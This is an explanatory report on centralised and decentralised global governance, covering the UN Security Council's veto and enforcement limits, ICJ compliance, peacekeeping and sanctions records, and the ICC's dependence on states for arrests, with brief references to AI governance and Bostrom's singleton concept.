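# Centralised and decentralised global governance: weak enforcement, concentrated power and the case of AI

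## What centralised and decentralised governance mean

Global governance is the set of rules, institutions and habits by which states handle matters that cross their borders, such as war, trade, disease, the climate and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). There is no global government, and roughly two hundred states each govern their own territory. When they want common rules, they negotiate treaties and found organisations. Much of the time, they watch one another and adjust their own behaviour. Governance is centralised to the degree that one body makes the rules, monitors behaviour, judges breaches and enforces its judgments, and decentralised to the degree that many bodies share this work.

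Proposals for a single authority over all humanity go back to antiquity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). In the early fourteenth century, Dante wanted a universal monarch because two equal rulers in a dispute need someone with jurisdiction over both. In 1795, Immanuel Kant expected rule by such a monarch to end in despotism. After the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Albert Einstein argued for a world government that would hold all offensive weapons. The debate about AI is much younger. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp complained that nobody had yet asked what the history of international institutions implied for AI governance.

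### Sovereignty and consent

Inside a country, a legislature can pass a law that some people oppose, and the police can make them obey it. They can do this because the state has sovereignty, which is supreme legal and coercive authority over a population and a territory. No one has such authority over the states themselves. Thomas Hobbes, who gave the classic account of sovereignty in *Leviathan* (1651), still thought leagues between states were lawful, and profitable "for the time they last".

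The United Nations Charter of 1945 starts from the same position. Article 2 bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of all its members and bars it from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The only exception is when the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security, orders enforcement measures in response to a threat to the peace.

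If nobody can impose rules on states, states have to agree to them. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no duties for an outside state without that state's consent, and an amendment normally does not bind a party that does not agree to it. A state can often join with a reservation, which excludes or changes a clause for that state, provided that the reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose. Once bound, a party must perform the treaty in good faith, cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking it, and can leave only as the treaty or the general rules on withdrawal allow. The convention voids any treaty obtained by unlawful force but has no equivalent article on economic pressure, so a weak state may sign under such pressure and still count as having consented.

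Treaty negotiators mostly cannot outvote a minority the way a legislature can. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, describes treaties as bargains among sovereign equals, which need consensus or something close to it. He allows for exceptions, such as customary law, which grows out of what states do and binds a state unless it regularly objects to a new custom. A few "peremptory" norms, such as the ban on genocide, bind every state whether it agrees or not.

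A state can, however, consent once to an institution and then be bound by many later decisions. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, members agree in advance to carry out the Security Council's decisions. A government that joined in the 1950s therefore accepted decisions about conflicts and technologies it could not have imagined. Such consent is one way a central authority could arise without conquest, but it weakens over time because it eventually binds people who never gave it. Article 2 also directs the organisation to ensure that even non-members respect its principles so far as peace requires, which is hard to reconcile with a strict rule of consent.

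### The four functions

Governing involves making rules, monitoring what actors do, judging whether a particular act broke a rule, and enforcing the rules, which means forcing actors to obey a rule or punishing them for breaking it. Different bodies can do these four jobs. In 1713, for example, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a European federation with a permanent congress that would judge every dispute between its members but have no army of its own. If a prince ignored the congress, the other members would arm and attack him together, at common expense.

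Cihon and colleagues treat centralisation as a spectrum, with trade near the centralised end because so much of it falls under the World Trade Organization (WTO), and environmental policy much further towards the decentralised end. A single scale works for comparing issues, but it hides how much centralisation can vary between one institution's functions. The WTO, for example, has common rules and common panels to hear disputes, but leaves retaliation to the member that wins a case. The table therefore places six bodies on the spectrum separately for each function. Five of them exist. The last row is a hypothetical world government with the minimum features listed by the international lawyer Richard Falk, plus inspection, because his list includes disarmament, which would have to be verified.

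| Body | Who makes the rules | Who monitors | Who judges | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | The Council, whose decisions bind all members | The Council may investigate | The Council itself | The Council gives the order; members carry it out |
| International Criminal Court | Member states, by treaty | The Court's prosecutor | The Court's judges | States, which make the arrests |
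| World Trade Organization | Members, by consensus | Members, with a secretariat | Dispute panels; the appeals body lost its quorum in 2019 | The injured member, by authorised trade retaliation |
| European Union | Common institutions, often by majority vote | The European Commission | The EU's Court of Justice | The Court can fine states; national authorities do most of the rest |
| Federal state | The federal legislature, within its powers | Federal agencies | Federal courts | Federal police and, in the last resort, the army |
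| World government | A global legislature | Global inspectors | Compulsory third-party settlement under law | Global forces, with states disarmed |

States have given international bodies the power to judge far more readily than the power to enforce. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, has judges and a prosecutor but no police force. On paper, the UN Security Council has the widest enforcement powers of any international body. It may order members to cut economic relations, communications and diplomatic ties with a state, and it may authorise action by air, sea or land. But it depends on its members' soldiers, and any of the five permanent members can veto such measures. It is also a political body that decides both whether someone has threatened the peace and what to do about it.

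A federal state differs in two ways from everything above it in the table. Its officers act directly on people and companies, whereas an international body usually has to address a government and rely on it to act. Its forces are also ordinarily stronger than any a province can raise. Falk's list requires general and complete disarmament of states and regions, which is meant to give a world authority the same advantage. Whether a police force or army provides strong enforcement depends on what the target can put up against it, so a world authority facing states that kept nuclear weapons would have much weaker enforcement than a federal government, even if its constitution gave it similar powers.

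### Compliance without enforcement

Compliance is behaviour that matches a rule, whatever the reason for it. An institution's enforcement gap is the difference between the rules it can make and the obedience it can compel. This gap can be large even when members nearly always comply, because states choose the rules they sign and may choose ones they would follow anyway, so counting violations is not a reliable way to measure it.

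For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas that roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect, as Raustiala recounts, but the quotas changed almost nothing. It later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data, which weak monitoring had missed, so actual compliance was lower than recorded. States can also comply by accident. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, their pollution fell, and they met the terms of many environmental treaties without doing anything to implement them.

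Raustiala separates compliance with a rule from its effectiveness, meaning the desired change in behaviour that it brings about. A rule can also be effective when compliance is poor. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet the standards of the United States' Clean Air Act. In the late 1980s the city could exceed the federal ozone limit on 180 days in a year, but the estimate for 1999 was under 60. The city was still violating the standards, but the improvement was probably a success for the law, although other causes may have contributed.

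In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) use a story about school orchestras to illustrate the problem with compliance rates. A school board member finds that orchestras with far fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has not noticed that the under-rehearsed orchestras switched to easier pieces. Likewise, states seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so a compliance rate cannot be interpreted without knowing how much the treaty demands. Downs and colleagues propose to measure this by the treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

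They also give a simple model of why depth matters. Two states each have a tariff of 100 per cent and agree to lower it. Both would gain from the agreement, but either could gain more for a while by cheating while the other complied. The only deterrent is the threat that the victim will return to high tariffs for some number of periods. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the threatened punishment must be longer. If each state values next period's gains at 95 per cent of this period's, a 5 per cent cut needs a threat of only two periods of high tariffs. A cut of about 37 per cent needs the threat of a permanent tariff war, and no threat of this kind can sustain a deeper cut. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern explains how shallow treaties can show excellent compliance with hardly any enforcement.

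Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who had observed high compliance and little punishment, and had concluded that enforcement hardly mattered. The record does not support that conclusion either, because an enforcer whom everyone fears would also produce high compliance and little punishment. Measuring an enforcement gap requires cases in which a state, preferably a powerful one, badly wanted to break a rule, and some idea of what it would have done without the rule. Such cases are scarcer and more disputed than compliance statistics.

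### Four kinds of world order

A world government is a single authority with binding power over all states or all people. There has never been one, so the examples are proposals. In 1946, Einstein proposed one with a constitution approved by governments and nations, the power to settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision, and sole control of offensive weapons.

"Singleton" is a wider term. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The agency need not be a state. One of his examples is a moral code whose followers favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can check on one another well enough, everyone else benefits from joining, and the code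 could come to guide all of society without a government. A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would also be a singleton. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach, and by the same test neither would one that a well-armed province could defy. The term describes where final control lies, not how it is used. Bostrom adds that a singleton may be an elected republic and may contain as much variety as a liberal democracy does.

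Under hegemony, one state dominates the rest while they remain legally sovereign. The monetary order of the non-communist world after 1945 is an example. Other countries tied their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised foreign governments that it would exchange their dollars for gold at a fixed price. In August 1971 President Nixon ended the exchange without consulting them. A hegemon can provide some of what a central authority would, such as a common currency or protection for shipping, but other states have not agreed to be governed by it and cannot easily make it follow its own rules.

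Polycentric governance is governance by several independent centres of decision that adjust to one another. Internet governance comes close to this. As Cihon and colleagues describe, different forums deal with technical standards, cybercrime, human rights online and warfare, and the UN's Internet Governance Forum, where many of these subjects are discussed together, has no mandate to merge even their principles. Without mutual adjustment, governance is merely fragmented, and its separate bodies may work against each other. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, for years encouraged manufacturers to replace the chemicals it was phasing out with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. One environmental treaty was therefore worsening the problem that the climate treaties existed to solve, and no body had the authority over both to stop it. The parties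 eventually amended the protocol, which was a slow form of adjustment.

### What is at issue

Whether to centralise further depends on two quantities that are hard to estimate. The first is how many arms races, polluted commons and contradictory rules a central authority would prevent that separate states, bargaining by consent, would not. The second is how much it would add to the risk of tyranny and of uncorrected error. Bostrom thinks that some singletons would be very good, but concedes that with a bad one "all the eggs are in one basket". No rival state would be left to overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers.

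The answer need not be the same for all four functions. A global inspectorate with no army could give states much of the information they need to trust one another and would be of little use to a tyrant, but it could not stop a powerful state that had decided to cheat.

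## How the United Nations enforces its decisions, and where it cannot

The Security Council's response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 was the closest it has come to enforcing peace as its founders intended. Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter sets out the steps, and Article 39 requires the Council to first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Council made that finding on the day of the invasion and demanded that Iraq withdraw. Without such a finding, it can investigate a dispute and recommend a settlement, but it cannot order sanctions or force. The Charter does not define these three terms, so the Council has wide freedom to decide when its powers apply.

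Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order measures short of armed force. On 6 August 1990, the Council used this power to ban nearly all trade with Iraq and occupied Kuwait. Such an order binds every UN member, but the Council has no customs officers and no courts to fine smugglers. Article 48 leaves enforcement to the members, so each government has to write the ban into its own law and police its own companies.

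Under Article 42 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can use force if it considers that sanctions have failed or would fail. In November 1990 it gave Iraq until 15 January to leave Kuwait, and authorised the states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" after that date. Iraq did not withdraw, and a coalition led by the United States drove its army out by the end of February 1991.

### The missing UN army

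The Charter sets out a different way to fight wars. Under Article 43, all members undertake to make troops and facilities available to the Council when it calls for them. Special agreements would have fixed the size, type, readiness and general location of each member's contingent, and a Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, would have directed the forces.

No state ever signed such an agreement. The Military Staff Committee began working on the terms in 1946, but its members soon disagreed about how large the force should be, where it should be stationed between wars, and who should supply what. The Soviet Union wanted every permanent member to contribute equal forces of the same kinds. The United States, which had by far the strongest navy and air force, wanted each to contribute what it was best at. These disagreements stemmed from the fear that a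 rival would dominate the force. The talks had stalled by 1948.

Because the duty to supply troops takes effect only through these agreements, the Council has never been able to order a member to send soldiers. Instead, it authorises willing states to fight. Those states pay for the campaign, choose the commanders and largely decide when to stop. Agence France-Presse's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) notes that such mandates are rare. The Gang Suppression Force in Haiti also relies on states that volunteer. The Council extended its mandate on 29 September 2026 with 12 votes in favour and China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*.

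UN permission to use force is enough when a strong state already wants to act, as the United States did in 1990, but it does little for a victim whom no strong state wants to defend.

### The voting rule and why the founders accepted it

Under Article 27 of the Charter, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In practice, an abstention does not count as a veto, so China could let the Kuwait mandate pass without voting for it. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only on decisions about peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions or the use of force against itself.

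*Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, an organisation that tracks the Council's work, explains how five states came to hold the veto. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed on the arrangement at Yalta in February 1945. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, every member of the League's Council had been able to block action, so confining the veto to five states looked like an improvement. The League had also suffered from the absence of the United States, and the veto gave the great powers a reason to join the UN and stay. They also did not want a majority to be able to commit their armies to a war they opposed.

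Smaller states objected that the veto violated sovereign equality and would make the power relations of 1945 permanent. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate at the founding conference in San Francisco, replied that if they went home and reported that they had defeated the veto, they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his copy of the draft.

Connally was bullying them, but there was a serious argument for his position. If a majority could order military action against a great power, the result could be a world war under the UN flag. The founders preferred a UN that could not act against the strongest states to one those states would leave or fight.

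### Korea and Ukraine

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council because the government in Taiwan still held China's seat. With no Soviet delegate present to veto it, the Council found a breach of the peace and recommended that members help South Korea. It then asked them to put their troops under an American commander, who could use the UN flag. The Council could do little more after August, when the Soviet delegate returned and could veto its resolutions.

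The General Assembly, where every member has one vote, adopted a procedure called Uniting for Peace in November 1950. When a veto stops the Security Council from acting, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend collective measures, including force. It has used this procedure to recommend force only once, in February 1951, when it called on states to assist the action in Korea. Scholars still dispute whether that call added anything to what the Council had already decided.

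In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and, a day later, vetoed a draft Security Council resolution on the invasion that eleven members supported. The Council then referred the matter to the General Assembly. Russia could not veto the referral because it counted as procedural. On 2 March, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw, but the Assembly cannot bind states to its resolutions, and Russia continued the war.

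To repel an invasion, the UN needs a Security Council decision that no permanent member vetoes and an army willing to fight the invader. Korea is sometimes cited as proof that the UN can enforce peace when it has the will, with the Soviet boycott as the lucky accident that made this possible, but the boycott removed only the threat of a veto. In both Korea and Kuwait, the United States was also ready to supply most of the outside force, and the invader had no nuclear weapons. If Russia had missed the vote in 2022, the Council could have condemned the invasion of Ukraine and ordered sanctions, but it would still have needed an army willing to fight Russia.

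### What the veto counts leave out

Permanent members cast 320 vetoes against 264 drafts and amendments from 1946 to the end of 2025, according to Security Council Report. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of them, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 21 and France 18. The other two were cast in private meetings, and the official records do not identify who cast them. Many of the early Soviet vetoes only kept new members out of the UN. The United States has vetoed more than any other member since 1970, most often to protect Israel, while France and Britain have not used the veto since 1989. Vetoes blocked ten drafts in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade. But permanent members cast 47 vetoes between 2015 and 2024, more than the 36 they cast in the previous 25 years.

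Vetoes in the Security Council fell in 2025 to their lowest level since 2021, according to the United Nations. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list shows two that year, both cast by the United States on the Middle East. But the Council also adopted fewer resolutions than in 2024, and fewer of them unanimously. It passed 44 in 2025, as its president told the Assembly in the United Nations' *General Assembly Urges Deeper Analysis of Inaction in Security Council Annual Report*. The decline seems to have continued in 2026, with 18 resolutions in nine months, based on the numbering from resolution 2811 at the end of December 2025 to resolution 2829 on 29 September 2026.

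A count of vetoes has the same weakness as a count of treaty violations, because sponsors who expect a veto water down their draft or never put it to a vote. In April 2026, Bahrain proposed a resolution on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping lane out of the Persian Gulf. The Gulf states had wanted permission to use force, but the sponsors took that out. *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026) reported that they diluted the text repeatedly in the hope that Russia and China would abstain. Both vetoed it anyway. Had they abstained, the statistics would have recorded a success for the Council, even though the prospect of a veto had already removed the permission to use force. In the Assembly's debate on the 2025 report, Myanmar's delegate complained of "de facto vetoes" that had paralysed the Council's work on his country.

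The veto can also disable sanctions that are already in force, as the dispute over Iran shows. When the Council suspended its sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, it included a "snapback" clause. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid and held that the sanctions had expired permanently that October.

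On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a draft to extend the panel of experts that would monitor the sanctions, although it had eleven votes (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). The sanctions committee could not work either, because the Council had not agreed on a chair. Britain insists that the sanctions bind every state. It may be right in law, but with no official monitors and two permanent members denying that the sanctions exist, the regime depends almost wholly on the states that already favour it. The snapback clause had prevented permanent members from vetoing the return of sanctions, but they could still veto the arrangements needed to enforce them.

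Since 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Permanent members that cast a veto have so far always attended to explain it, although they do not have to. These meetings make a veto more embarrassing but cannot overturn it.

### The International Court of Justice as a second route

A state with a legal grievance against another state can also take it to the International Court of Justice in The Hague. The court needs the consent of both sides, though they may have given it years earlier by signing a treaty that sends disputes there. Article 94 of the Charter obliges each party to comply with the court's decision. If one does not, the other can go to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary" recommend or order measures, but any permanent member can veto them.

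In 1984, Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and supporting the contras, rebels fighting its government. The United States denied that the court had jurisdiction and, after losing on that point, stopped taking part. In June 1986, the court ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs, and that it owed compensation. Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council, where eleven members voted in October for a draft resolution calling for full compliance, but the United States vetoed it. In 1991, a new Nicaraguan government with better relations with Washington dropped the case.

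Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025) point out in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* that the Council has never used its power to enforce a judgment. States have nevertheless obeyed most judgments. A 2004 survey by the lawyer Constanze Schulte, which they cite, found only four cases of open and wilful defiance, including the Nicaragua case, and even in those the loser sometimes complied partly or late. But another study they cite put full compliance at 80 per cent for decisions from 1946 to 1987 and 60 per cent for those from 1987 to 2004. For provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect the parties' rights until the final judgment, a 2023 estimate put compliance at about 50 per cent and falling. Myanmar, Russia and Israel have all largely ignored such orders in recent cases about genocide or allegations of it.

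Garay and colleagues conclude that compliance has declined. They are probably right, but the decline does not show that states have become more lawless. The court used to hear only one or two cases a year, so a few refusals could change the percentages a great deal. It has also begun to rule on wars in progress, as when it ordered Russia to stop its invasion. Obeying such an order requires a state to give up far more than obeying a ruling on fishing rights, so it tests enforcement in a way that most earlier judgments did not.

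Garay and colleagues propose letting more states enforce the court's rulings. International law already allows a state injured by another's breach to respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as freezing the offender's assets or suspending a treaty. Countermeasures must be proportionate, reversible where possible and aimed at restoring compliance, and they cannot include force. Garay and colleagues argue that a state that defies the court injures every other state, because the ban on war only makes sense if there is a working peaceful alternative. The duty to comply would then be *erga omnes*, or owed to all other states, and any of them could take countermeasures without waiting for the Security Council.

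Whether states that were not directly injured may take countermeasures is legally contested. The UN's International Law Commission, which drafted the rules on state responsibility, regarded the practice as "embryonic" and controversial, and left the question open. There is also a danger that countermeasures by many states will be disproportionate in total even if each is proportionate. To prevent this, Garay and colleagues propose coordinating the countermeasures, perhaps through a standing body.

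The practical difficulty seems greater to me than the legal one, because states with a right to enforce may still lack the means or the will. Under this theory, Namibia could lawfully freeze American assets, but doing so would barely affect the United States, and the likely retaliation could be ruinous for Namibia. The proposal would be most useful against medium-sized states with many trading partners, or where large economies already want to act and need a legal basis.

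### Money and troops

The UN also depends on its members for money. The Assembly divides the organisation's expenses among them. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a state that owes two full years of contributions loses its Assembly vote, but there is no penalty for owing less. Article 19 does not affect votes in the Security Council, so a permanent member that stopped paying altogether would keep its veto.

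At the end of 2025, UN members owed about $1.6 billion to the regular budget, which was about $3.7 billion for that year. Cattafi and Peña Llanes (2026) write in *80 Years of Structural Crisis in Multilateralism With Deep Contradictions Still Unresolved* that the UN also relies heavily on voluntary contributions, to which donors often attach political conditions.

Peacekeepers are the nearest thing the UN has to its own troops, although the Charter never mentions them. Governments lend soldiers and police to one mission at a time, and the missions normally deploy with the host government's consent. The UN had eleven active peacekeeping operations in 2025. That October, with more than 50,000 soldiers and police in the field, UN officials announced that they would have to send home about a quarter because members had not paid enough to fund the missions the Security Council had ordered.

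### What peacekeeping and sanctions achieve

Even so, peacekeeping has a good record. Page Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), compared civil-war ceasefires with and without peacekeepers. Peacekeepers tend to go where peace is most fragile, so a raw comparison would understate their effect. After adjusting for this, she found that their presence cut the risk of renewed war by more than half.

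*Beyond Keeping Peace* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2014) examines UN missions sent to African civil wars while fighting was still going on. It compares monthly deployment figures from 1992 to 2011 with the number of battle deaths. In its model, an increase from no UN troops to 10,000 is associated with a fall of over 70 per cent in battle deaths. Troops can stand between the two sides and make a surprise attack harder. The study found no similar benefit from unarmed observers.

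Neither study is an experiment, and the UN may choose its missions for reasons that the statistical analysis does not account for. But judging by the factors researchers can observe, the UN mostly sends peacekeepers to harder conflicts, which would make missions look less effective than they are, so the results are more credible. The results apply to civil wars in which the government usually accepted the mission and the armed groups were fairly weak, and are little guide to whether the UN could stop a major power's army.

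UN sanctions have a weaker record. *Targeted Sanctions* (Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho, 2016) divides the UN's targeted sanctions since the early 1990s into some sixty episodes and scores each against its aims. An episode counts as effective only if the target largely did what the Council wanted and the sanctions helped bring this about. By this test, sanctions made a target change its behaviour about 10 per cent of the time. They succeeded in limiting what a target could do, for example by cutting off weapons or money, in a little over a quarter of episodes, and in signalling disapproval about as often.

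These scores rest on the researchers' judgement, and the effect of sanctions is hard to isolate because the UN nearly always combined them with diplomacy, peacekeepers or other pressure. Still, the gap between coercing and constraining is large, and it makes sense because coercion succeeds only if the target gives in, while an arms embargo can work without the target's cooperation if its neighbours police their borders.

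### Would abolishing the veto close the gap?

Abolishing the veto is very unlikely because it would require an amendment to the Charter, which under Article 108 needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. If any nine votes had been enough to pass a resolution, the drafts on Ukraine in 2022, on Hormuz in April 2026 and on the Iran panel in September 2026 would all have passed, since each received eleven.

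The Iran panel would have gained the most from abolishing the veto. Experts who trace shipments need salaries and access to documents but do not need military force, and some states would have cooperated with them even if Russia and China did not. Abolition would also matter a great deal where a permanent member protects a government but would not go to war for it. Russia has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria since 2011. Without those vetoes, the Council could have acted against the Syrian government, which was much weaker than Russia, although military action would have been dangerous once Russian forces began fighting alongside it in 2015.

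In Ukraine, by contrast, the United States and its European allies kept their armies out of the fighting largely because they feared a nuclear war, not because of the veto. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of collective self-defence, so they could have fought alongside Ukraine at its request from the first day of the invasion, without a Council vote. They sent weapons and money instead. A Council resolution authorising force would not have changed the nuclear danger, and without Article 43 agreements the Council could not have ordered them to send troops.

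A binding order for sanctions would have added a legal obligation for China and India to stop trading with Russia. They might not have obeyed, and punishing them would have required enforcement against two more large states that also have nuclear weapons.

Abolishing the veto could therefore widen the enforcement gap for the strongest states. The Council could set more rules for these states but would be no better able to make them obey. It might also lose them as members, which was the founders' main worry, and with them much of the money and military power it relies on to enforce its decisions against everybody else.

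## How the International Criminal Court depends on states for arrests

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague has no police of its own, so it depends on states to arrest suspects. Enforcement should still be easier for the court than for the Security Council, because the court tries people rather than states. A few police officers could arrest Russia's president at a foreign airport, while the Security Council would need an army to drive Russia out of Ukraine.

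States created the court through the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty that took effect in 2002 and now has 125 members. The court's 18 judges deal with four crimes, which the ICC's *The Court Today* (2024) lists as genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression.

### From jurisdiction to verdict

The court can normally act only if the crime took place on a member's territory or the suspect is a member's national. A non-member can also accept its jurisdiction, and the Security Council can refer a situation to it, as the Council did with Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. The court must still stand aside if a state is genuinely prosecuting the case. Its appeals judges did so in March 2026, leaving Edmond Beina's case to a special court in the Central African Republic, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action (2026).

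| Step | What the court does itself | What it needs from states |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Judges rule on whether the case falls under the statute | Membership or acceptance by a state, or a Security Council referral |
| Investigation | The prosecutor collects and assesses evidence | Access to territory, witnesses and records |
| Warrant | Judges issue it if they find reasonable grounds to believe the suspect committed the crime | Nothing |
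| Arrest | The court sends a request | Police detain the suspect, and a national judge checks his identity and the procedure |
| Surrender | Court staff receive the suspect | The government hands him over |
| Confirmation of charges | Judges decide whether the evidence justifies a trial | Nothing |
| Trial | Judges hear the case and give a verdict | Witnesses and documents |
| Sentence | Judges set the prison term | A state that volunteers a prison cell |

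Article 86 of the Rome Statute obliges members to cooperate fully with the court. Article 87 lets the court send them requests, and Article 88 requires them to have procedures in national law for carrying these out. Under Article 89, a member must arrest and surrender a suspect when the court asks. A member that sees a legal obstacle should consult the court. Non-members have no such duties unless they agree to help or the Security Council orders them to, as it did with Sudan and Libya.

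Article 63 requires the accused to be present at trial. An absent defendant cannot instruct his lawyers properly or respond to witnesses, and a court that convicted him would probably have to try him again once he was caught. But the rule also lets a suspect prevent his trial by avoiding arrest. In 2017, judges issued a warrant for Iyad Ag Ghaly, a jihadist leader in Mali, and the ICC states that his case will remain at the pre-trial stage until he is arrested and transferred.

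Judges may confirm charges without the suspect present if he has fled or waived his right to attend. In September 2025 they held a confirmation hearing without Joseph Kony, the Ugandan rebel leader, twenty years after issuing a warrant for him. They confirmed the charges, but his trial cannot begin without him.

If a member's refusal to cooperate breaches the statute and prevents the court from doing its work, Article 87(7) allows the judges to make a formal finding against it. They can then refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, where all the members meet, or to the Security Council if the Council referred the situation to the court. The statute lists no penalties for either body to impose. *Cooperation Without Consequence* (Johari, 2026) describes the members' duties as optional in practice. The Security Council issued one presidential statement on Sudan in response to repeated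 requests from the court, and any permanent member could veto stronger measures.

### How many warrants lead to an arrest

States have carried out somewhat more than a third of the court's public arrest warrants, and about half are outstanding. *ICC and its arrest warrants* (Sharma, 2024) counted 21 arrests from 59 warrants in November 2024, with 30 suspects still at large and most of the others dead. The Philippines and Germany have since made further arrests. According to the University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court*, the court has issued more than 60 arrest warrants and nine summonses, and 32 suspects were at large in early 2026.

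These figures exclude secret warrants, which judges use so that suspects are not warned against travelling. The ICC's *Report on the activities of the International Criminal Court* (2025) excludes confidential pre-trial work, but notes that it has increased. The share of warrants that states execute also depends on whom the court pursues. According to Snyder's commentary for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, 47 of the 54 people the court had indicted by the early 2020s were African. Critics take this as evidence of bias. Part of the explanation is that several African governments asked the court to investigate wars on their own territory, and it went on to indict rebels whom those governments were fighting and wanted arrested.

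Recent warrants have more often named powerful people. At the start of 2025, the court faced for the first time the prospect of no future trials, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *High-Profile Targets, Empty Courtrooms?* (2026).

### Why the Philippines arrested Duterte

Rodrigo Duterte was president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022. Prosecutors accuse him of creating, funding and arming death squads as part of a "war on drugs". Philippine authorities acknowledge 6,252 deaths, while prosecutors estimate as many as 30,000. His lawyers deny that the state had a policy of murder.

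Duterte withdrew the Philippines from the Rome Statute in 2019, but the court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while a country was a member. The charges cover deaths from 2013 to 2018, when the country was a member, and the appeals judges confirmed the court's jurisdiction in April 2026.

The court's judges issued a confidential warrant for Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine leader, on 7 March 2025. Four days later Philippine officials arrested him and put him on a plane to the Netherlands, according to HeadTopics' *Rodrigo Duterte ICC trial opens in The Hague*. He pleaded not guilty when his trial opened on 30 November 2026. He is the second former national leader to appear before the court over alleged crimes in office, according to Daily Maverick's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte goes on trial at ICC* (2026). The first, Laurent Gbagbo of Ivory Coast, was acquitted in 2019. A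 verdict on Duterte is unlikely before 2028.

The arrest was possible because Duterte had lost his political protection. His daughter Sara had become vice-president in 2022 in an alliance with President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who refused to cooperate with the court while the alliance lasted. After it collapsed, Marcos's government carried out the warrant within days of its issue and presented this as assistance to Interpol, the international police organisation. Sara Duterte calls the case politically motivated. She may well be right about why the government surrendered her father, but that has no bearing on whether he is guilty.

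### Why nobody has arrested Putin or Netanyahu

In March 2023 the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. In November 2024 it issued one for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, on charges that include using starvation as a weapon of war in Gaza. Both men deny the accusations. Neither Russia nor Israel is a member of the court, and each man leads the government whose police would have to arrest him at home. The court therefore has to rely on member states to arrest them when they travel.

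Putin visited Mongolia, a member of the court, in September 2024. Mongolia lies between Russia and China, and a government spokesman said it imported 95 per cent of its petroleum products and over a fifth of its electricity from its neighbours. That October the judges found Mongolia in breach of its duty to arrest him. They later rejected its attempts to reopen the decision, but Mongolia suffered no penalty.

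In October 2025 Putin went to Tajikistan, which hosts a Russian military base and depends heavily on the wages its migrants earn in Russia. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on non-cooperation* (2025) records that the Assembly's president had written to the government beforehand to remind it of its duties. Tajikistan later hosted Putin again, and on 20 November 2026 it gave notice that it was leaving the court.

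Hungary, which did not depend on Israel in this way, received Netanyahu in April 2025. Its government was his political ally, and it announced during the visit that it would leave the court. In July the judges found Hungary in breach for not arresting him. Its ambassador then told the Assembly's Bureau, a smaller committee of members, that the warrant was a political tool. The Bureau "took note" of his statement, according to minutes from the ICC Assembly of States Parties (2025). Johari presents Hungary as proof that a member can defy the court and leave without penalty. In May 2026, however, days before its withdrawal would have taken effect, Hungary decided to stay, and it still faced no penalty for letting Netanyahu go.

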